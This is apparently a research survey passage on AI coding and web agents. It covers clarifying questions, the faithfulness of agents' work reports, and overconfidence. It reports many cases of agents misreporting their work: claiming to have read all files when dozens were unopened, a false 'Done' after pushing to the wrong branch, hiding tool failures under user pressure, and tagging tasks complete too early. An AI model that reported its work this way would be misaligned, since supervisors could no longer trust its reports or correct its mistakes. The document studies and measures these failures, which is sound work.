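Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that model families failed in different ways. The two GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief and carried on, and an agent that hasn't noticed a gap in its information has no reason to ask about it. In one run, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, yet GPT-5.4 used it to represent "stable economic conditions". Wrong beliefs made up between 76% and 89% of these models' reasoning failures on SQL tasks without the tool, and that share changed little when they had it.

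Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong but failed to act on it. Without the tool, it submitted output despite clear evidence that the output was wrong in 45% of the SQL failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure is rough because it comes from only 20 failures. Claude also tended to keep exploring without running the decisive query, and it used up to five times as much text as the other models.

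Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, 6.6 per task compared with 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but many were broad or poorly targeted. Having someone to ask reduced the share of its tool-use failures in which it never made the critical call from 56% to 18%, and most of the remaining failures were wrong calls.

Later results from Trinh and colleagues suggest that a model family that rarely asks in one version can ask much more in the next, although they treat these patterns as stable properties of each family. With `ask_human`, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software repairs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on those repairs was 55%, about twice that of GPT-5.4.

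### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of +0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had uncovered. They trained it on 120 tasks from one field, either SQL or software repair, and tested it on 30 other tasks from each field.

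Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose on the new tasks. Training on SQL also improved the model's questions in software repair, and training on software repair improved its questions in SQL, though the gains were smaller. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than which details SQL tasks tend to omit. However, the test had only 30 tasks per field, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

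The reward is also generous to questions. In a task with four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, 0.55 in all. If a question has probability $p$ of hitting a new blocker, asking pays when

$$0.55\,p - 0.1\,(1 - p) > 0,$$

which holds for any $p$ above about 15%. An agent that followed this reward perfectly would ask many questions that it expected to be irrelevant. A company that wanted fewer interruptions would need a larger penalty.

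### Freelance software jobs

By October 2026, researchers had tested much newer models on incomplete requests. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then builds the software without further contact, and a task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test.

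SWE-Clar prompts the agent to inspect the materials, ask focused questions and check that it understands what the client expects. The test is therefore better at measuring an agent's questions than its decision to ask. It does test the decision to stop asking, since the agent chooses when to begin coding.

Of nine models, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash solved the fewest, 39%. Li, Wang and colleagues also gave two cheaper models different amounts of access to the client's requirements:

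| Tasks solved | No contact with client | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding recovered 62% of the gap between having no contact with the client and having the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Much of the remaining loss seems to come from stopping the questions too soon. In typical conversations, the nine models began coding after the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, although they could ask any number of questions. They could work out some of the others from the project files. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

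### Who asks without being told to

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, let agents decide whether to ask questions, up to a limit of five. GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 people, such as an older adult on a modest income or a manager with a deadline, and rewrote 74 web tasks in their words, often leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Across nine models, average completion fell from 69% of requirements with the original wording to 44% with the rewritten requests.

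On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of runs. These percentages cover all the rewritten information requests, including those with nothing missing. GPT-6 Astra also asked questions in 21.1% of runs with the original, complete requests, so whether it asked seems to have depended little on whether anything was missing.

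Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, and 15% of them were about an omitted requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were reasonable, because many users had asked to review the work before the agent sent or booked anything. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted a review, compared with 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the review runs were requests for confirmation.

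Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss. Among runs that scored lower than with the original request, 17% lost points solely on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent worked on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong. In another 11%, the agent stopped as the user had requested, but the automatic checker marked the run as a failure because the agent hadn't sent the offer or made the booking.

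Newer models do not always ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026), models followed sometimes ambiguous instructions about where to place pieces. Working from text, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 23.8% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 8.8% and GPT-4.1 on 1.6%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked too rarely to tell whether they did so more often when an instruction was ambiguous. GPT-5.5 did much better than its predecessor on HiL-Bench, so how readily a model asks evidently depends on the kind of task as well as the model.

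### Separate scores for the request and the action

An agent might ask better questions if it rated the clarity of a request separately from its confidence in its own actions. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this idea in June with a prompt that requires the agent to give two scores at every step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action will help. Request uncertainty is how unclear the goal is, from 0 when it has only one reasonable meaning to 1 when critical details are missing. The agent scores request uncertainty before choosing an action and must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or higher.

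Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, and ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based world. For example, "Put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev tested whether the agent asked questions in the altered tasks and not in the others. The F1 score here has the same form as Ask-F1 but counts tasks instead of single questions. The comparison methods gave only one confidence figure per step, with or without a memory of earlier figures.

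On average across five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B), separate scores raised F1 on the household tasks by 73% over a single score without memory and by 36% over a single score with memory. On the shopping tasks, separate scores gave the best F1 for every model.

These gains are less impressive when compared with always asking. An agent that asked for clarification on every task would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. The method with two scores averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Accuracy is a fairer measure here because it also counts the times an agent correctly didn't ask. The method made the right decision in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is about the same as chance. Separating the two kinds of doubt helps, but the scores models write down don't reliably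 show whether a request is complete.

The best cut-off also differed between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. The extra scoring may have distracted the agents from their tasks. Average task success was 28.6% with a single score, 27.8% when the agent remembered earlier scores and 27.0% with two scores. In some failed runs, the agent debated at length whether the goal was clear and then thought very little about what to do.

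### When an answer comes too late

A good question can still come after the agent has done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reasoned in May that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself. If $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing information, the value of an answer at that time is at most

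$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr).$$

The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Under that assumption, a missing goal should be the most urgent thing to clarify, because almost everything an agent does depends on its goal, while a missing data source affects only some steps.

To test this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks with missing information from LHAW, an earlier benchmark, and supplied that information partway through without waiting for the agent to ask. They measured how far along a run was relative to the usual length of a run with complete instructions. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-calling tasks. The table gives the share of task-model pairs that succeeded at least once in three attempts.

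| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas: data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: data source | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

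On MCP-Atlas, a missing goal did almost no harm if the agent was told the goal 10% of the way through the run, but being told halfway through was almost no help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action.

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the conclusion in their summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers of every type beat no answer. The one clear shortfall on MCP-Atlas was for late answers about the data source, at 25% against 33% with no answer, a gap of about two of 28 combinations. The results probably differ from the conclusion because an agent can rewrite code, so its early actions commit it less than the formula implies. Some of the software repairs were also so short that all five answers arrived at the first action, which makes the results look less sensitive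 to timing.

The researchers also let three of the models decide for themselves whether and when to ask, in 300 sessions of simulated office work from a set called TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judged by MCP-Atlas, those questions came far too late to help with a missing goal. But on the office tasks, supplying a missing goal even 10% of the way through made no measurable difference, because the models failed most of the tasks anyway, so these sessions don't show how much asking late hurt the models' work.

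SWE-Clar gives stronger evidence for asking questions early. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of tasks when it had to finish asking questions before coding, but only 26% when it could keep asking while it coded. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well by the end when they could keep asking. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have put off questions because they could ask later, and then never asked them.

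HiL-Bench seems to support asking later, since its blockers mostly appear during the work. But agents in SWE-Clar could read the project files before asking, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could not examine the database first when its recall fell to 11%. An agent apparently does best to examine the available material and then ask before it builds anything, but it still needs a way to ask about gaps that only appear once it has started.

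### What too many questions cost

Suppose an agent's best guess has probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess would waste $L$ minutes, and a question takes $c$ minutes of someone's time. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

$$p\,L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a question about the forty refunds takes two minutes and reversing them would take an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in thirty. It should not ask what to name a variable, even if it has no idea which name the developer prefers. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will get one of these cases wrong.

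Questions can also become less effective as an agent asks more of them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real", and that having people click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. Someone who has approved twenty harmless actions is likely to approve the next one without reading it, even if it is important.

Some agents ask many needless questions. On HiL-Bench's software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, but only 26% targeted a blocker, so about 3.5 per task were irrelevant. GPT-5.4 asked about one irrelevant question per task, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the blockers.

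*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures the average number of conversational turns before the agent obtains each missing detail. Among eleven older coding agents, the average ranged from 1.5 turns for GPT-5-Coder to 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The measure ignores details that the agent never obtains, so an agent that asks one easy question and then guesses the rest would get a perfect score. It is useful only alongside a measure such as recall.

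Requiring agents to ask doesn't help either. Li, Cao and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask at least one question before acting. The agent took about nine more steps per rewritten request, and completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, which is well within chance. On the original action tasks, which already included the information the agent needed, success fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from pass to fail because the simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the task, such as the wrong year, and the agent followed it.

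Part of that harm comes from the simulated user, which added details absent from the task in 78% of its answers during the main experiment. In SWE-Clar, where another model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them, asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 49%. SWE-Clar's requests also left out far more information. An agent gains most from asking when the request lacks information the agent needs and the person answering has it.

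## Do agents' reports of finished work match what they did?

A busy supervisor may read only the report an agent gives at the end of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But the pull request was tied to a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main copy. The developer found out because the pull request still showed conflicts.

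An unqualified "Done", like "all tests pass" in the double-charge example, gives the reader no reason to check anything. Spot checks might not have helped here, because the merge and the tests were real.

### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

Suppose a manager asks an agent to review 100 files and the agent opens 60. Reporting that it read all 100 would be an overclaim. Describing its findings without mentioning the other 40 would be an omission. Stating that it read 60 and only searched the rest for passwords would be an admission.

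None of these labels depends on the quality of the review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of a payments service when it had left 46 unopened, yet it found three of the four defects that the researchers had planted. Claude Fable 5 admitted that it had only searched parts of another set of files, and it missed the one planted defect even though it had opened the file that contained it.

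### What agents claim about files they never opened

Those examples come from OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. It compares what agents report about a review with what their trajectories show. Each of its five tasks asks for a one-page brief on a large set of files:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
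| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan for a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review and didn't push them to hide anything. The commercial models ran in their own companies' coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The largest set of files took up 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the commercial models, so those models all had room to read every file.

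A file counts as "touched" if a tool call showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A search that prints one such line is enough, but a list of file names is not. A file also counts if it was read by a subagent, a helper agent that some models launch to share the work.

By this measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 classed 52.8% of the reports from those 774 runs as overclaims, 27.5% as omissions and 19.6% as admissions. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions "misleading". Agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

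| Number of runs | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, as share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
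| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest model if the benchmark counted only false statements, but in more than half of its runs it didn't mention the gap in its work. Such omissions can be hard to spot because every statement in the report may be true. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never looked inside 85 of them. In an extreme case of overclaiming, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

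### Does overclaiming hide real mistakes?

Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they overclaimed, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen every line needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. If the agents that overclaimed their coverage had described it honestly, they would have missed the same defects, but their readers would have known there was more to check.

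Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, 76.8%, so a candid report does not indicate a thorough review. Their rate was higher partly because a large share of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The mix of tasks may also affect the 1.8 figure, since Smyth and colleagues calculated it from all five tasks combined.

### Whether the measure or the judge distorts the result

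The benchmark counts a review as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it didn't read every line, which almost certainly makes agents look better than they are. Agents touched every file in 32.1% of runs but read every line in only 19.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark counted this as a complete review. A stricter measure would find more incomplete reviews and probably more overclaims.

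Leaving a file unopened may not always be a fault. Someone planning a team's work from 519 documents might sensibly skip those that an index marks as low priority. The 67.9% figure is therefore weaker evidence against the agents than the 80.4% figure. An agent with a good reason to skip files can still mention that it skipped them, and the prompt asked about exactly that.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was given each report and the list of untouched files but not the full trajectory. Smyth and colleagues had it classify all 774 reports eight times. Its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of reports, and most disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the combined figure. The judge is therefore consistent, but people might not agree with it. A Claude model might also be lenient towards other Claude models, and repeating its judgements wouldn't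 reveal that.

Identifying overclaims depends least on the judge, because a claim like "I read all 221 modules" has little ambiguity. Judging omissions depends on what a reader would assume when a report leaves something out. Even without counting omissions, more than half of the incomplete reviews contained a false claim of full coverage.

The tasks are a bigger limitation of this result than the judge. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead agents to overclaim, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The 55% therefore does not estimate how often agents mislead people in everyday work, and the table does not fairly rank companies.

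### Using subagents

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the reading among subagents reduces incomplete reviews. In another 1,200 runs with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, they required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%.

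But 94% of the reports on the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading, up from 81%. One reason may be that a main agent passes on what its subagents claim. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in Claude Opus 5. The reviews that stay incomplete even with help may also differ in their mix of tasks.

Subagents reduced misleading reports from 46% to about 31% across all 600 runs in each condition, because they left agents with fewer gaps to conceal. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty, which is right for incomplete reviews. But a supervisor receives every report without knowing which reviews are incomplete, so the rate across all runs is the relevant one for them.

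### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) measured a rate closer to ordinary use by sampling work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the agent's earlier actions, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The study does not break this rate down by model.

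This 37% can't be compared directly with OverclaimBench's figure, because OverclaimBench checks only what an agent claims about its coverage, while Yang and colleagues checked every claim they could about the agent's work. A single wrong count in a long report was enough for the report to count as unfaithful. Claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the records did not count as unfaithful, so the true rate may be higher. The developers had also chosen to log their sessions publicly, and may not use agents the way a company's staff do.

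Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 100 contained more than one, so a supervisor who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report.

Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claims go wrong, using a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

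| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next try. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after reducing a checker's output to a line that showed only that the check had run. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without ruling out the others. |
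| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. |

In most of these cases the agent did real work but claimed more than it had achieved. The plugin passed its test in 19 milliseconds, but the test never involved the program the plugin had to work with. Yang and colleagues suggest that an honest report would give the test result and add that startup in the real program had not been checked.

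Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenges than of those that users do challenge. A user notices quickly when a plugin hangs, but may never learn that an agent blamed the wrong component for a bug.

### What an unfaithful report costs

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 more minutes. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. In the pull-request case, the agent had to work out which copy of the project the request followed, connect to it, push the changes again and confirm that they had arrived.

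The minutes cover only the agent's writing and tool use, so they leave out much of the developer's effort, including time spent reading or thinking. They also include work that was needed anyway, since someone would have had to update the pull request even if the agent had admitted it was still out of date. The false "Done" added the time before the developer noticed, plus whatever they did in the meantime on the assumption that the work was finished, but the study doesn't measure either.

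Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the report.

### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra extract the checkable claims from a report and compare each one with the agent's records. They compared it with a simpler baseline in which the same model had the same records but looked for unfaithful claims without guidance about the categories. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

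| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93% | 80% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful claims. The published scores imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful. Out of 100 claims, FaithDetector would therefore flag about 18 of the roughly 20 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about two faithful ones.

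One agent reported that it had built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the baseline didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that installing some packages had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

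The comparison shows that a language model can find most false claims in a report when it has the agent's full records. A person with only the report would have had to open the code or try the list to catch the infinite-scrolling claim. The comparison doesn't show that the categories themselves caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also had a fixed procedure for examining claims one by one.

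### Reports after a tool fails

In many of these cases nothing warned the agent that its claim was false. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what models say when a tool error has just given them that warning. It used 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because a web page was unavailable, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The model saw the user's request and the failed tool call, then wrote a reply. People labelled 3,600 replies from six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron Super 3 and three small models (Amazon Nova Micro, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B).

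Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. Another told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose what had gone wrong. The last was an "evidence contract", a form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and the next action.

| | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
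| Claimed a success that hadn't happened | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

With basic instructions, nearly all the false successes came when the user insisted on a choice between fixed options or asked the model to conceal the failure. Among the three larger models, the rate was 85% for prompts with fixed options. When the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer, the rate was close to zero and the models almost always admitted that the tool had failed. Each of the five kinds of prompt made up a fifth of the tasks, and the overall rate for these models was 28.5%, which implies a rate of roughly 55% when the user asked the model to conceal the failure.

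The evidence contract looks like an easy and effective fix, but the study tested it only on tasks where the tool had failed, so the results can't show whether the contract also leads agents to report problems when everything has worked. The labels may be somewhat biased, because the labellers could recognise the contract's format, and Zhu and colleagues did not report how often two labellers agreed. The contract also changed the wording, rules and layout all at once, so it isn't clear which of these changes helped.

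### Progress reports during the work

A supervisor may also depend on reports before an agent has finished. Many agent frameworks stop when the model signals that the task is complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a GPT model declared a phone-support task complete when the connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

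Researchers added a rule to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag showing whether the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had partly finished the task or had completed it. They compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated system. Of the 11 models that ran on all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. The table shows results for four of the models that usually included it. In the table, tags from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are scored without regard to a formatting error that would have made many correct tags count as wrong.

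| Correct tags | Before acting | Partly finished | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

Most errors in the middle of a task understated progress. In the five models that did worst at that stage, between 82% and 90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, and the rest claimed completion too soon. Some of these errors may come from how the models interpreted the tags. An agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another could reasonably tag itself "ready to act", but the rules reserved that tag for agents that hadn't changed anything yet. The errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation.

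The newest models did well in the middle stages but then understated completion. After the work was complete, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 tagged only 48% to 64% of messages correctly, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Many of these messages came before the customer had confirmed the problem was gone. Waiting for that confirmation is sensible, even if the benchmark counts it as an error.

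Claude Opus 5 was slow to declare customer-service tasks complete, but it overstated what it had done in 36 of 100 file reviews. A supervisor can't correct for both tendencies by being equally skeptical of everything the model reports.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios that let them test reports at chosen moments. In six of the seven models (all but GPT-5.5), including three Qwen models and two versions of DeepSeek V4, correct reports were 29 to 89 percentage points less common during a task than at the end. In these scenarios, the models mostly left out the report or made another tool call rather than naming the wrong stage.

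Agents falsely reported completion much more often when another system was responsible for the remaining work. Researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, even though the task was just as incomplete as before. The models may have used "completed" to mean that their own part was over. That would be a harmless misunderstanding in conversation, but a framework that stops work at a "completed" tag would leave the last step undone.

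### What developers' own tests found

AI companies also test whether their models report honestly, and their results look better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test of how honestly the company's models summarise coding work. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with different safeguards.

Anthropic gives the model a record of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests. A new message asks the model to summarise the work, sometimes after praising it. Anthropic chose records in which an earlier model had written a misleading summary. Previous Claude models were dishonest more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than every other Claude model in the comparison.

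Mythos 5 did less well when a prompt required a tool it didn't have. It avoided making up a result in 87% of these cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also lists examples of the model overclaiming in the company's own work, including one where it claimed to have tested something end to end when it hadn't.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to encourage dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave this out of its final message. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting and omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage this behaviour. OpenAI warns that the rates on the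 coding tasks don't represent normal use.

This progress did not continue evenly. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so developers who use the models without such instructions may see more of them.

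### How Fable 5 can do well on one test and badly on another

Claude Fable 5 overclaimed in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs, three months after Anthropic reported good results for the same underlying model on honest summaries. The results differ partly because Anthropic compared the model with older ones, most of which did very badly. A model can be much more honest than one that misleads people over half the time and still overclaim often.

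The two tests also differ in what the model must do to report accurately. In Anthropic's test, it only has to mention a failure it has already been shown, while in OverclaimBench it has to check its own work for gaps. Fable 5 opened 41 of the billing service's 100 files and claimed to have read the full source. It got no error message about the other 59, so it would have had to compare the files it had opened with the full list. An agent that doesn't make this comparison can easily describe the review it planned instead of the one it did.

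Results for two other models support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra almost always admitted a visible tool failure when Zhu and colleagues put no pressure on them. But on OverclaimBench, they misled the reader in 83% and 90% of their incomplete reviews, respectively. Evidently, the same models can report an error they have just seen and still fail to report that they skipped work.

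Task length probably contributes to the difference too. Anthropic describes its tests of diligence, including this one, as relatively simple "toy" evaluations, and warns that their short records make them less predictive of the long tasks where these failures are most likely. The model in Anthropic's test was also summarising another model's work, while Fable 5 in OverclaimBench was reporting on its own. Training that rewards appearing to succeed could make a model more inclined to overclaim in either case, so it doesn't explain the difference.

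No one has tested these explanations directly. One test would be to give Fable 5 the record of another model's half-finished file review and ask for a summary. If it still claimed that the review was complete, the lack of a visible error would matter more than whose work it was. Adding a count of the unopened files to the record would show whether the model reports a gap when the record states it explicitly.

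## Why do models state more confidence than their accuracy supports?

Agents sometimes claim too little, but their percentages, forecasts and reports more often express too much confidence. Researchers have proposed causes in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text; in post-training, when developers train it further on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers; and in use, when someone gives it a task. The evidence for these causes ranges from controlled experiments to pure argument, and the best-known explanation rests mostly on argument.

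### What next-word prediction teaches

In pretraining, a model's penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over text $x$ from the training distribution $p$, the loss of a model $\hat{p}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right].$$

Overconfidence increases this loss. Suppose only two words can follow a phrase, and the first does so 60% of the time. A model that gives the first word a probability of 80% has an average loss of $-0.6\ln 0.8 - 0.4\ln 0.2 = 0.78$. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives it 60%. With enough text, training should therefore pull token probabilities towards the true frequencies.

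*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that training should make a model calibrated in a limited sense. The proof takes all the outputs to which a model assigns more than a certain probability, and compares their total probability with how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have little mismatch left. The proof covers only one cut-off, whereas a low expected calibration error (ECE) requires a match at every level of confidence.

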